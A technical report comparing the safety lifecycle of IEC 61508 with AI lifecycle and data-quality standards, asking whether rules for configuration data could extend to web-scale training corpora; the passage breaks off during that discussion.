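# Data Engineering and Knowledge Acquisition in AI Lifecycle Standards, and Whether They Can Be Applied to Web-Scale Training Data

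## How safety standards and AI standards describe the life of a system

Data engineering is the work of collecting, cleaning and labelling the data from which a model learns. Knowledge acquisition is the work of finding what experts, documents and databases can provide on a subject and putting it into a form that a program can process. Recent international standards for the life of an artificial intelligence (AI) system cover each kind of work separately. IEC 61508, the older general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, was developed for engineers who write down what a machine must do and then program it to do so, and none of its lifecycle phases is named for data or knowledge. This absence matters more now that large language models get most of their behaviour from trillions of words of text, taken largely from the web.

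### The safety lifecycle in IEC 61508

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, issued the first edition of IEC 61508 as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998). The second edition, published in 2010, is still current. Voting on a third edition of the general part, IEC 61508-1 (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition early in 2027 (*Standards Development*).

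Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection functions working correctly. *Safety-critical software in machinery applications* (Malm, Vuori and colleagues, 2011) notes that a pipeline's walls can be thinner if a control system limits the pressure. This is attractive because software is cheaper than steel, but anyone near the thinner pipe then depends on the software. Closing a valve when the pressure gets too high is an example of a safety function, which keeps the equipment in a safe state or returns it to one. Software can do harm only through the equipment it controls, as the University of Edinburgh's *IEC 61508 Introduction* notes, so the analysis starts with the equipment and its hazards.

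How dependable a safety function has to be varies with the risk. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most demanding. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a hardware part will fail, but for a single system that acts only on demand, the standard does not allow them to claim an average probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000 per demand. Software failures are harder to estimate because software does not wear out. Its faults are mistakes in specification or design, and every copy contains them. IEC's draft of the third edition (2025) says that nobody can in general quantify the probability of such failures, but it allows developers to treat the target as achieved if they have met all the requirements of the standard. Much of the case for software safety therefore depends on how people did the work and on the records they kept.

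The standard organises that work into an overall safety lifecycle. Each phase has its own objectives, inputs, outputs and requirements. "E/E/PE" stands for "electrical/electronic/programmable electronic". SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden, in *Functional Safety*, reproduces the sixteen phases:

1. Concept: understanding the equipment and its surroundings.
2. Overall scope definition: drawing the boundary of what the analysis covers.
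3. Hazard and risk analysis: finding what can go wrong, how badly and how often.
4. Overall safety requirements: stating what has to happen for the risk to become tolerable.
5. Overall safety requirements allocation: dividing those requirements between electronic systems and other measures.
6. Overall operation and maintenance planning.
7. Overall safety validation planning.
8. Overall installation and commissioning planning.
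9. E/E/PE system safety requirements specification: the detailed requirements for the electronic safety system.
10. E/E/PE safety-related systems, realisation: designing and building the hardware and software.
11. Other risk reduction measures, specification and realisation: a blast wall, for example.
12. Overall installation and commissioning.
13. Overall safety validation: showing that the installed system meets the safety requirements.
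14. Overall operation, maintenance and repair.
15. Overall modification and retrofit.
16. Decommissioning or disposal.

The list has hardly changed since 1998. The first edition also had sixteen phases, but it split realisation into three phases according to technology and had no separate phase for the requirements of the electronic system. The 2025 draft keeps the 2010 list. When engineers modify a system, they return to whichever earlier phase the change affects and work forward again from there.

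Software has its own lifecycle within phase 10. In IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025), the software volume of the series, this lifecycle begins with a specification of the software safety requirements and a plan for validating the software. Developers then design the architecture, choose tools and programming languages, produce a detailed design, write the code, and test the modules individually and together. Next they integrate the software with the hardware, write procedures for operating and modifying it, and validate it against the safety requirements. The draft covers later modifications in a separate clause.

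Verification accompanies each of these steps. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* quotes the standard's definition, which requires someone to demonstrate in each phase, by analysis, mathematical reasoning or tests, that the outputs meet the phase's objectives and requirements, given its specific inputs. A design reviewer compares the design with the requirements, and a tester compares the running module with its design. Validation checks the whole safety system against its safety requirements.

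Malm and colleagues report that most software defects arise in the requirements and the architecture, before anyone writes code, which is a good reason to check at every step. A missing requirement is also among the hardest faults to find, because testers derive their tests from the specification and so don't test for what it omits. According to the chapter on verification, the standards also have no term for software that meets its specification but behaves badly in circumstances the specification left out.

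### Phases, processes and stages

Other engineering standards divide the same work differently. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), usually cited as 15288, describes processes for systems of any kind, and its companion, 12207, does the same for software. Neither is specific to safety. The processes in 15288 fall into four families: agreements between buyers and suppliers, support from the wider organisation, technical management, and the technical work itself. Users can choose which processes to apply throughout the stages of a system's life, and the standard does not prescribe a life cycle model or development method.

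The life of a house illustrates the difference between stages, processes and phases. Construction is one *stage*, and the decades of living in the house are another. A stage is a period in which several kinds of work may go on at once. Buying materials is a *process*, a set of activities with a purpose (the right materials at an agreed price) and outcomes (a contract, a delivery, a paid invoice). It belongs to no single stage, because the owners buy bricks during construction and roof tiles twenty years later. Laying the foundations is like a *phase* in the sense of IEC 61508. The builders start from definite inputs, the drawings and a soil survey, and produce a definite output, a slab that an inspector compares with the drawings before the walls go up. If the owners later want another floor, the engineer returns to the foundations and works upwards again, much as phase 15 requires.

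Phases and processes therefore describe different things. A phase list fixes the order of work and the handovers between steps, while a process list describes kinds of work and leaves their order largely open. Work can be necessary without having its own phase, as buying materials is when building a house. The AI standard ISO/IEC 5338 names an AI data engineering process and IEC 61508 names no phase for data, but this difference does not alone prove that the safety standard has no requirements for data.

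### Artifacts, baselines and the trail between them

Safety standards and AI standards both need something tangible to control and check. Suppose a hazard analysis for a chemical plant finds that a vessel could burst. The engineers write a requirement, R-12, that the inlet valve shall close within two seconds if the pressure exceeds 8 bar. A designer assigns R-12 to a pressure-monitoring module, and a programmer writes the function that compares each sensor reading with the limit. A tester then writes test T-12, which feeds in a simulated reading of 8.1 bar and times the valve.

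The hazard analysis, requirement, design, source code, test and test result are all *lifecycle artifacts*, work products that the lifecycle requires people to specify, keep, check and trace. Traceability means that a reader can start from the burst vessel and find the line of code and the test that deal with it, or start from the code and learn why it exists. For software at safety integrity level 3, the standard highly recommends traceability in both directions between the system's safety requirements and the software's safety requirements.

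An artifact becomes a *configuration item* once it has an identity and a version and nobody can change it except under control. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for developers and assessors, lists what has to be under such control as a minimum:

- the safety analysis and requirements;
- specification and design documents;
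- source code modules;
- test plans and results;
- verification documents;
- existing software that the developers build in;
- every tool and development environment used to create or test the software.

A *baseline* is an approved, fixed version of one or more configuration items. People judge later changes against it. Release 1.0 of the pressure shutdown might consist of version 3 of the requirements, version 7 of the code and version 4 of the tests. If operating experience then suggests a limit of 7.5 bar, someone files a change request, an engineer works out what else the change affects, a responsible person approves it, and the tester runs a revised T-12. The new set of versions becomes the next baseline. Under the guide, developers should also be able to rebuild earlier baselines, so that an investigator can reconstruct what was running on the day of an accident.

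*Verification* means checking, with objective evidence, that a work product meets its requirements. In this example, T-12 provides part of the evidence for the code. Reviewing the design against R-12 provides evidence for the design and can catch a mistake before there is any code to test.

The safety integrity level determines how strong the evidence has to be. The 61508 Association reproduces an informal scale of rigour from an annex of the standard. At R1, the lowest grade, acceptance criteria are limited or missing, as in field trials or tests that rely on the tester's judgement. R2 requires objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. R3 requires systematic reasoning that the required property holds, of which formal proof is the clearest case. The annex recommends at least R1 for safety integrity levels 1 and 2,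 R2 where available for level 3, and the highest rigour available for level 4. Assessors also have to be more independent of the developers at higher levels. An independent person is enough at level 1, while the standard highly recommends an independent organisation at level 4.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers usually start making one with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. Extraction software then strips out menus, advertisements and formatting code and keeps the text. Filters discard pages in unwanted languages, spam, machine-made gibberish and some harmful material, using simple rules and smaller models that score each page for quality. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, which are common on the web. Finally, the developers mix the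 remaining web text with other sources, such as books, computer code, scientific papers and text generated by other models, and decide how much weight to give each source. The result is the pretraining corpus, which developers measure in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. A frontier model's corpus contains trillions of tokens.

Pretraining turns the corpus into a model. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out essentially random. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares that prediction with the token that actually follows and nudges every parameter so that the right token would have been a little more probable. In symbols, for a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, the program looks for parameters θ that make the loss

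L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

as small as possible across the corpus. Predicting text well takes grammar, facts, arithmetic and some grasp of how people argue, and the model picks these up because they lower the loss. Post-training then adapts the model to tasks and conduct. It learns from example answers, from people's or other models' judgements about which of two answers is better, and from repeated attempts at problems whose solutions a program can check.

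Engineers write the code for the crawler, the filters, the training program and the network's design. None of that code contains the model's answer to a medical question or its tendency to refuse certain requests. Both come from the parameters, which are learned from the data. In the pressure shutdown, an assessor can find the line of code that sets the 8 bar limit and trace it to R-12. If a neural network had instead learned from plant records when to close the valve, there would be no such line, and the engineers would change its behaviour mainly by changing the records and retraining it. ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology* (2023), uses retraining on newer, more representative data as its example of how an AI system's life cycle differs from that of ordinary software.

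The data thus does part of the job that requirements and source code do in a conventional system. Applying the discipline used for the pressure shutdown to a frontier model raises two questions. The first is whether the steps that supply data and knowledge have a counterpart in IEC 61508, perhaps under another name. The second is whether developers can carry out those steps as rigorously as that standard requires, with stated requirements, controlled versions and objective checks, when the data is a corpus of trillions of tokens gathered largely from the web.

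## Where the AI lifecycle documents place data

Three documents describe the life of an AI system, and they place data differently. ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), sets out processes that an organisation can follow and claim to conform to, including one for data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines a lifecycle in its policy principles, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and that lifecycle has had a separate data phase since 2024. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which provides vocabulary for the other AI standards, describes a lifecycle with no separate data stage.

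These documents are easier to compare using an example, such as a factory camera that has to spot scratched or dented metal housings on a production line. Engineers photograph 40,000 housings, and an inspector labels each photograph as sound, scratched or dented. The engineers then train a model on most of the photographs and keep the rest for testing.

### Data as a process in ISO/IEC 5338

The drafters of 5338 started from 15288 and 12207, the general process standards for systems and software, and sorted their own processes into three types:

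- *Generic processes* are identical to those in the older standards. Infrastructure management is an example.
- *Modified processes* keep the purpose they had in the older standards but come with notes on what is different about AI. Acquisition is an example, because a company that builds AI systems may need to buy datasets as well as products and services.
- *AI-specific processes* do not derive directly from any process in the older standards. There are three: knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering, and continuous validation, which means testing a model after deployment.

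The other 30 of the standard's 33 processes come from the older standards, with or without changes.

The standard lists eight ways in which AI systems differ from traditional ones, and "reliant on data" comes closest to explaining why there is a new data process. Because a machine learning model's behaviour comes from data rather than code, ISO/IEC call for particular attention to the data used for training, testing, verification and validation. If all the photographs of dented housings come from the night shift, when the lighting is different, the model may learn to recognise the lighting instead of the dents, and a reviewer could read the whole training program without finding the fault.

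Two other entries on the list concern data. The first is that a model's performance can decay in use. If the factory changes supplier and the new housings are shinier, the live pictures no longer resemble the training photographs, a change engineers call data drift. The team then has to collect and label data again, so the data work continues after release. The second is that developers of AI systems often refine their requirements as they build prototypes and meet unforeseen situations, whereas traditional applications start from fixed and well-defined requirements. This is awkward for safety engineers, who expect to trace each test to a requirement written beforehand.

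In ISO/IEC 5338, AI data engineering is clause 6.4.8. It comes after system analysis and knowledge acquisition and before implementation. Knowledge acquisition is the process that matters most for models built by hand from expert knowledge. The final draft of the standard, from August 2023, has these clauses in the same order. The standard does not prescribe a particular life cycle, so the processes need not be carried out in clause order.

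ISO and IEC sell the full standard, and the free sample ends before clause 6.4.8, which is about three pages long. Other clauses in the sample show that the process covers acquiring data, preparing it and keeping it up to date. The clause on project planning mentions gathering, labelling and pre-processing. The clause on knowledge management refers readers to 6.4.8 for data lineage and provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to it. The camera team would therefore take or buy the photographs, crop them to the same size, have the inspector label them, note the shift and camera for each one, and add new photographs when the housings change.

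Building the model has no process of its own. Training belongs to implementation, and retraining to implementation or maintenance. Rob van der Veer (2024), whose firm, the Software Improvement Group, was directly involved with the standard, explains in *ISO 5338 AI systems standard* that model engineering fits perfectly into the existing implementation process from a lifecycle perspective. This argument is reasonable because implementation turns the design of a component into the component itself. A programmer does this by writing code and a machine learning engineer by running a training program, and in both cases colleagues then integrate and test the result. Conventional programming has no step comparable to assembling the tens of thousands of examples that a trained component's behaviour comes from.

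In practice, the boundary between data engineering and implementation is less clear. If the camera misses scratches near the rim, the engineers can add photographs of rims, which is data engineering, or have the model use sharper images, which is implementation. They will probably try both in the same week. The planning clause allows for this, since under it repeated experiments are expected and creating a model can require gathering and labelling data.

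### No data stage in ISO/IEC 22989

The life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989 has eight stages:

1. Inception
2. Design and development
3. Verification and validation
4. Deployment
5. Operation and monitoring
6. Continuous validation
7. Re-evaluation
8. Retirement

Elsewhere, the document defines a group of data terms, lists data among the general concepts of AI, has separate entries for training data and for validation and test data, and describes how an AI system gets from data to predictions, decisions and actions. The vocabulary also separates data from information and knowledge. Data comes from measuring the world or abstracting from it, information is data in context, and knowledge is information that someone has abstracted and organised for a purpose. For example, the brightness of a pixel is data, the fact that the pixel belongs to housing 1,204, photographed at night, is information, and the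 generalisation that scratches near the rim usually come from a worn clamp is knowledge.

Although the lifecycle has no data stage, the camera team handles photographs in several of its stages. At inception, the team asks whether the factory produces enough defective housings to photograph. It collects and labels photographs during design and development, uses the held-back ones for verification and validation, and compares live photographs with the training set once the camera is running. A single data stage would overlap with all of these stages.

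The stages in ISO/IEC 5338 come from ISO/IEC 22989, and a diagram groups the technical processes under them. Stages can run at the same time, and a team can go back from verification to design. The example life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989 marks continuous validation as a stage for systems that keep learning during operation. ISO/IEC 5338 extends it to other systems, because data drift can make a fixed model worse.

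*MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-stage planning method for high-risk AI systems: conceptualisation, data, development, deployment, maintenance and decommissioning. Data has its own stage because the model may not exist yet at that point, or may be under revision, and because data quality continues to affect model quality. The separation is also meant to allow for different providers at different stages. If the factory bought its photographs from another company and trained the model itself, the data stage would end with a delivery that somebody has to accept.

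Elia and colleagues consider their stages broadly in line with the OECD lifecycle, which they say mirrors 22989. The OECD lifecycle and 22989 match less closely on data than this suggests, because the OECD now lists data separately and 22989 does not.

The scheme also adds "quality gates" to the lifecycle, an idea from product development, where a gate is a decision point at which people review the work against criteria. For each design decision, the proposed gate records the information the decision depends on, the method, the open questions and the risks. The camera team could set a gate at the end of the data stage and refuse to start training until each type of defect appears in at least 1,000 photographs. The same criterion would work just as well in a lifecycle without a data stage, as long as somebody had to apply it before training began.

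### How the OECD changed its lifecycle

The OECD adopted its Recommendation in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In the original lifecycle, collecting and processing data was part of a phase with the name "design, data and models", which also covered planning, design and building the model. The definition thus had two levels, with phases at the top and activities inside them. In May 2024 ministers adopted a version with a single level. The OECD lifecycle now typically includes these phases:

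1. Plan and design
2. Collect and process data
3. Build models or adapt existing models to specific tasks
4. Test, evaluate, verify and validate
5. Make available for use or deploy
6. Operate and monitor
7. Retire or decommission

The OECD uses the word "phase" more loosely than IEC 61508 does. The OECD's phases have no specified inputs and outputs, often repeat, and need not occur in order. They are closer to "stages" in the vocabulary of the engineering standards.

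In an April 2024 report to its Council, the OECD (2024) justified the change on grounds of clarity and accuracy. It described the old definition as still accurate and relevant, but the OECD's own framework for classifying AI systems and its work on risk and accountability already used a simpler list with one level, as did the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report called the simpler version "substantively the same but clearer" and did not suggest that developers had been neglecting their data. The 2024 text is therefore not proof that governments had come to see data as a separate object of control.

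The new list could still make a practical difference. The OECD principles call on "AI actors", the people and organisations with an active role in the lifecycle, to apply systematic risk management to each phase. Under the 2019 list, the camera team could have written one risk assessment for design, data and models together. A team that takes the 2024 list literally would have to assess the photographs separately, and it may then notice that all the dented housings come from the night shift.

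Another provision calls for datasets, processes and decisions to be traceable, so that people can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. It applies throughout the lifecycle and would apply equally if the lifecycle had no separate data phase.

The change has also left part of 22989 out of date. An annex to that standard maps its life cycle onto the OECD's, but ISO/IEC published the standard in July 2022, almost two years before the OECD added a data phase to the life cycle in its Recommendation.

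### Standards that follow the data

Two further ISO/IEC standards are about data alone. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data life cycle framework* (2023), number 8183, is a response to a surplus of schemes. People were already using different data life cycles for data quality, bias and governance, and the drafters saw a risk that readers without the right background would misapply them. Their overarching framework has ten stages:

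1. Idea conception
2. Business requirements
3. Data planning
4. Data acquisition
5. Data preparation
6. Building a model
7. System deployment
8. System operation
9. Data decommissioning
10. System decommissioning

Idea conception, business requirements and system decommissioning concern the system as a whole. The organisation processes no data during the business requirements stage, but it does specify its data requirements then, based on its business goals and users' needs. The camera team, for example, would specify that it needs 1,000 photographs of each defect, in the lighting of both shifts, before taking any. The separate stage for decommissioning data is also useful, because the factory may scrap the camera and still want to archive the photographs, delete them securely or use them to train its successor.

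The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals with data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its parts cover the following:

- Part 1: an overview, terminology and examples
- Part 2: measures of data quality
- Part 3: requirements and guidelines for managing data quality
- Part 4: a process framework
- Part 5: governance
- Part 6: ways of visualising data quality, in a technical report

The final draft of Part 4, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), repeats Part 1's definition, under which data has quality if it meets the organisation's requirements for a specified context. Quality therefore depends on how the data is used, so the 40,000 photographs may be excellent for bare metal housings and nearly useless for painted ones.

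The published Part 4 of ISO/IEC 5259 has six steps for machine learning: data requirements, planning, acquisition, preparation, provisioning and decommissioning. Preparation, the longest, includes composing the dataset, labelling, assessing and improving quality, and de-identification, which would matter if workers' faces appeared in the photographs. The standard also covers learning without labels and reinforcement learning, so it applies to much more than datasets like the camera's.

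Of these documents, Part 4 comes closest to the step-by-step verification in IEC 61508. The principles in the ISO/IEC draft include measuring data against specified targets, checking at each stage that the process is on course to meet them, and documenting the results. The process can end with approval to use the data in the project. For example, the factory might allow at most 1% of labels to be wrong. A second inspector would relabel a random sample, and the quality manager would approve the photographs or send them back.

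### The same photographs in each document

| Document | Where the photographs belong | What the camera team would do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5338 | AI data engineering process; training belongs to implementation | Collect, label and prepare the photographs, record their origin, add new ones as housings change | Anyone who claims conformance must implement the process or justify leaving it out |
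| ISO/IEC 22989 | No separate stage | Use the terms training data, validation data and test data consistently | Vocabulary |
| OECD | Since 2024, "collect and process data"; before that, "design, data and models" | Assess the risks of the photographs and keep them traceable | Political commitment, not legally binding |
| ISO/IEC 8183 | Requirements in stage 2, the data itself in stages 3 to 9 | Specify defects and lighting, then plan, photograph, prepare, use and finally archive or delete | Framework whose stages do not all occur in every project |
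| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Six steps from requirements to decommissioning | Set a limit for wrong labels, measure them, correct them, approve the dataset | Guidance that can help an organisation meet the requirements in Part 3 |

### Whether a separate place creates a duty to check

Naming a data stage does not by itself create a duty. If ISO and IEC added one to 22989, the camera team would have a new heading for its project plan but would not have to prove anything new. The OECD's new phase has slightly more weight because the call for risk management refers to phases. Even so, OECD Recommendations are not legally binding. Governments that adhere to one make a political commitment to do their best to implement it.

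The separate process in ISO/IEC 5338 has a stronger effect because an organisation must implement all the standard's processes, activities and tasks to conform. If one is not relevant to the system, the organisation must justify leaving it out and document the reason. A factory that claimed conformance could not treat model training as part of implementation without mentioning the photographs.

The wording of the modified processes shows why it matters that data engineering is a separate process. In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For project planning, the activities and tasks of the older standards "shall apply", but 5338 adds no new ones and only lists AI matters that people should consider. Human resources, quality management and several other processes follow the same pattern. If the drafters had made data just another point to consider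 during implementation, a company could probably have claimed conformance after giving it very little thought.

This duty has limits. ISO/IEC 5338 is voluntary, and van der Veer describes its main use as structuring and improving work rather than as a standalone basis for certification. A standard for every kind of AI system can also hardly specify how many wrong labels are acceptable in photographs of metal housings, so that figure has to come from the factory's own requirements. If the limit is lax or missing, the factory can collect, label and prepare its photographs in an orderly way and still end up with a poor dataset.

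ISO/IEC 5338 acknowledges part of this problem in its clause on acquisition, which describes the contracting and acceptance of datasets as "very difficult to formalize". A factory that buys its photographs can easily specify their number and resolution in the contract, but it is much harder to write an acceptance test for whether they represent the housings that the line will produce next year. Under the same clause, further development or retraining is expected after acceptance to keep the dataset in line with what the business needs, so accepting a dataset is more provisional than accepting a pressure valve, for example.

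The ten-stage data life cycle in ISO/IEC 8183 is less binding than the single process in 5338. ISO/IEC 8183 says that each stage will often, but not always, be part of a data life cycle. The published text is also softer than the 2022 draft. It says that the idea for a system "can", rather than "should", take the form of one or more questions that the system can answer. Part 4 of the 5259 series is firmer about targets and verification, but it is guidance that supports the requirements in Part 3.

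A data stage leads to a real check when someone has written requirements for the data and someone else has the authority to reject data that doesn't meet them. Part 4 of 5259 and the quality gates of Elia and colleagues both provide for these requirements and this authority, neither of which depends on how many stages a lifecycle has. The OECD's traceability provision shows that a rule about datasets can exist without a data phase.

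### Current editions

As of May 2026, the first editions of ISO/IEC 5338 and 22989 were still the published versions. In April 2024, the catalogue entry for 22989, the 2022 vocabulary, listed an amendment on generative AI as under development. The first edition of ISO/IEC 8183 was current in May 2025.

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard without changes in June 2023 and did the same with ISO/IEC 5259-4 in May 2025. National standards bodies must then publish the text as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it, but this does not oblige companies to use it. The OECD Recommendation is next due for review by May 2029, within five years of its 2024 revision.

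## Whether IEC 61508 really has no counterpart for data

The argument that IEC 61508 has nothing like the AI data engineering process in ISO/IEC 5338 has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No phase of the IEC 61508 lifecycle is named for data.
2. No requirement in IEC 61508 governs data that shapes what a system does.
3. AI standards that cover such data therefore add something new.

The first premise is true of both the overall lifecycle and the software lifecycle in Part 3. In the contents list of the current Part 3, which the standards shop Standards.ie reproduces, the word "data" appears only in the title of Annex G, on "data driven systems". That annex alone makes the second premise doubtful.

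### Data counts as software

Part 3 applies to software, and the definition of software in Part 4 explicitly includes data, according to *Functional Safety of Data Configured Devices*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices. Suppose the engineers who built the pressure shutdown move the 8 bar limit from the code to a settings file so that they can use the same controller on vessels of different strengths. The file is still software by IEC's definition, so the requirements for safety-related software still apply to it.

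Several requirements are specifically about data. The 61508 Association (2023) includes these in its checklist for assessors:

- Configuration data has to be consistent with the safety requirements and compatible with the software that reads it.
- Developers have to express it as permitted ranges and authorised combinations of values.
- Operating parameters need protection against invalid, out-of-range or untimely values, unauthorised changes and corruption.
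- Whoever installs the data has to check that it arrived intact and completely replaced any earlier version.
- The developers have to keep master copies of released software and data for as long as the release is in operation.

The engineers might permit limits from 2 to 10 bar in the settings file, and allow a limit above 8 bar only with a thick-walled vessel. If someone types 80 instead of 8.0, the controller has to reject the value.

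The second premise is therefore false as it stands, although assessors may not check all of this in practice. Clause 7.4.2.14 is meant to keep faults out when data configures existing functions, but the checklist currently has no assessment requirements for it, and suitable training and competence can be enough. One likely reason is that The 61508 Association wrote its templates for the software inside devices such as smart transmitters, and they don't cover application software that engineers develop under sector-specific standards.

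### What Annex G involves

Annex G gives guidance on adapting the software lifecycle to data-driven systems, in which engineers develop the underlying functions under IEC 61508 and then use data to fit them to a particular site. The annex classifies these systems by how much of the application engineers can configure and by how powerful their means of configuration are, from plain parameter values, through restricted languages with some branching, to ordinary programming languages. More requirements apply as the configuration becomes able to do more.

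A laser scanner is a simple example. It sits at the edge of a robot cell, sweeps the floor with a beam and triggers a stop when someone steps into a zone. The manufacturer cannot know the shape of every cell, so an engineer sets the range, the resolution and the zones on site. For systems with only a few parameters, Analog Devices lists four basic tasks, which might look like this for the scanner:

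- *Specify the data items.* The depth of a zone is a number in millimetres, between 500 and 5,000.
- *Verify that the running system has the right data.* The engineer reads the values back from the scanner and compares them with the approved file.
- *Validate all combinations of the data.* With three sets of zones and two resolutions, the engineer needs six tests, each with an object entering the zones.
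- *Prevent changes after configuration.* The engineer locks the settings with a password.

These tasks are meant to catch ordinary mistakes. Someone may enter −1, give a value in metres instead of millimetres, or configure a feature that this model of scanner lacks. A download may corrupt the file. Two entries can also be valid separately but conflict, as when an engineer selects a low-power mode and a gain that needs high power.

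A railway signalling system depends on much more data. The generic product contains nothing about any particular line until engineers load the track layout, the routes through it and facts about the trains, such as their length and maximum speed. Annex G then adds three tasks: checking that the data is consistent, checking it against rules, and validating the data model by confirming that it matches the real track. For consistency, if the data lists section 15 as a neighbour of section 14, it must also list section 14 as a neighbour of section 15. A rule might be that every route starts and ends at a signal. Someone also has to walk the line and compare it with the plan, because a layout can pass the first two checks and still include a siding that the railway removed last year.

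Missing data is harder to find than wrong data. One of Analog Devices' examples is an air traffic database that is missing an obstacle. If nobody entered a new radio mast, the remaining entries can still be fully consistent with each other.

Annex G is informative, so a company can conform to the standard without following it. Analog Devices still concludes that engineers must specify any data that influences a safety function, enter or generate it under control, verify and validate it, protect it from unauthorised change and keep it under lifecycle control. The annex alone can't make all of this mandatory, but most of it follows from the general requirements for software once data counts as software.

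The third edition will rearrange this guidance. In the 2025 draft of Part 3, IEC moved data-driven systems to a new Annex J, also informative, which deals separately with systems that have minimal parameters and systems with comprehensive configurability. Annex G still covers application data and restricted programming languages. Analog Devices expects clearer text but no significant change in the requirements. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, but still listed the edition as in development after the November vote.

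The new annex is unlikely to resolve any questions about training data. According to the foreword of the 2025 draft, its only provisions on artificial intelligence are in the scope clause, and they only refer to outside guidance. There IEC mentions three classes of AI technology and refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which deal with AI in safety functions.

### Data with its own lifecycle on railways and in aviation

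Two industries have gone further than IEC 61508 and given configuration data its own lifecycle. The European standard for railway control software, EN 50128, and its successor, EN 50716, each have a separate clause for systems configured with application data. The data for a station has its own preparation plan, tests and verification. A supplier can therefore develop the generic signalling software once and repeat only the data work for each new station.

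In aviation, DO-200B covers the processing of aeronautical data, such as the runway positions and flight procedures in an aircraft's navigation database. It applies from the organisation that originates a value through to the people who use it. Its quality requirements include accuracy, resolution and traceability, and the required assurance level depends on how much harm a wrong value could do.

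Air traffic control on the ground uses configuration data too. ED-153, a European document on software for air navigation services, defines it as data that adapts a generic software system to one particular use (quoted in the glossary of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance*, 2026). The example is a flight data system that engineers set up for an airspace by entering the positions of its airways, reporting points, navigation aids and airports.

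The railway standard, EN 50716, already has a clause on application data, and its drafters could have put training data there. CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment from April 2026, instead leaves that clause unchanged and discusses training data in an annex on machine learning.

That annex divides machine learning into three steps: building a training dataset, building a model, and designing an algorithm to train it. CENELEC's drafters regard the second and third steps as conventional software engineering. If the trained function has to meet a safety integrity level, the code for the model and the training algorithm has to meet the normal requirements of the standard. But the drafters list making the dataset complete and accurate enough as one of four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving with existing techniques or those under development.

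They explain that machine learning is useful where engineers cannot write the full requirements as truth tables or logical formulas. The training data has to express those requirements instead, so it must include enough cases to make it unlikely that the system will meet a situation the data does not represent. Inspectors can compare a track layout with the track, but they have nothing equivalent to compare a training set with, because it has to represent situations that may not have happened yet. The amendment is still a draft and contains guidance rather than new requirements, but it shows that railway engineers with long experience of controlling application data see training data as a different problem.

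### The Data Safety Guidance

The Safety-Critical Systems Club is a professional network for people who work on systems that can hurt someone if they fail. Its working group on data, the *Data Safety Initiative*, says on its page that current safety practices and standards do not sufficiently address data. This supports a weaker version of the second premise, that requirements exist but practitioners find them too thin. The group's examples of what can go wrong include ships running aground, patients receiving too much radiation and an aircraft crashing after its crew tried to take off from the wrong runway.

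Version 4.0 of the guidance, released in February 2026, has three volumes, and the first contains everything an organisation must do to claim conformance. The guidance centres on a list of 24 properties that data can have. Most are familiar, such as integrity, completeness, accuracy, timeliness and traceability. A hazard typically arises when data loses one of these properties. For example, if a track layout loses timeliness, the signalling system works with last year's track, and if it loses completeness, a set of points may be missing.

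An organisation using the guidance first describes the system and its intended use. It then lists the data involved and links each risk to particular data and properties of that data. Next it assigns *data safety assurance levels*, which indicate how rigorously engineers should demonstrate those properties. These levels resemble the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 but apply to data instead of safety functions. The organisation has to justify each level, carry it through the design and produce matching evidence. It also has to look for missing and hidden data, and repeat the relevant analysis when the data or its use changes.

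The guidance does cover training data. In the foreword, the Safety-Critical Systems Club points out that large language models are useful because of the data behind them. It adds that even carefully curated machine learning datasets can contain bias, omissions and deliberately planted harmful examples (poisoning).

Three of the more recently added properties are relevant to a web-scale corpus. *Analysability* means that the data's size, type and format allow useful analysis, which the group considers necessary because data is now often very large and distributed. The *Goldilocks* property means there is neither too much data nor too little, which can matter when people have to review it. *Explainability* means that someone can explain the purpose and effect of the data, and especially of changes to it, to the people who need to understand them.

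The group names both machine learning training data and configuration data as examples under explainability. The effect of changing configuration data is usually easy to explain. For example, an engineer who increases the depth of a scanner zone can say that the robot will now stop sooner. If a developer adds 10,000 web pages to a corpus, the explanation will be much vaguer and may be wrong.

The guidance is a voluntary supplement, and any data objectives in an applicable standard normally take precedence over it. Further work on machine learning, large language models and generative AI is planned. The guidance is the broadest counterpart to data engineering in the safety field so far, but it lies outside IEC 61508 and is unfinished on the kind of data that matters most for a frontier model.

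### Training data as configuration data

Configuration data is the obvious candidate in IEC 61508 for a counterpart to a pretraining corpus. In both cases, engineers can change what the system does by changing the data rather than the program.

The first difficulty is that Annex G presupposes a working system. The data it covers adapts functions that engineers have already developed under IEC 61508, and in the simplest class it can select a built-in behaviour but not define a new one. Zone settings, for example, adapt the existing functions of a laser scanner, but a language model has no useful function for data to adapt before training.

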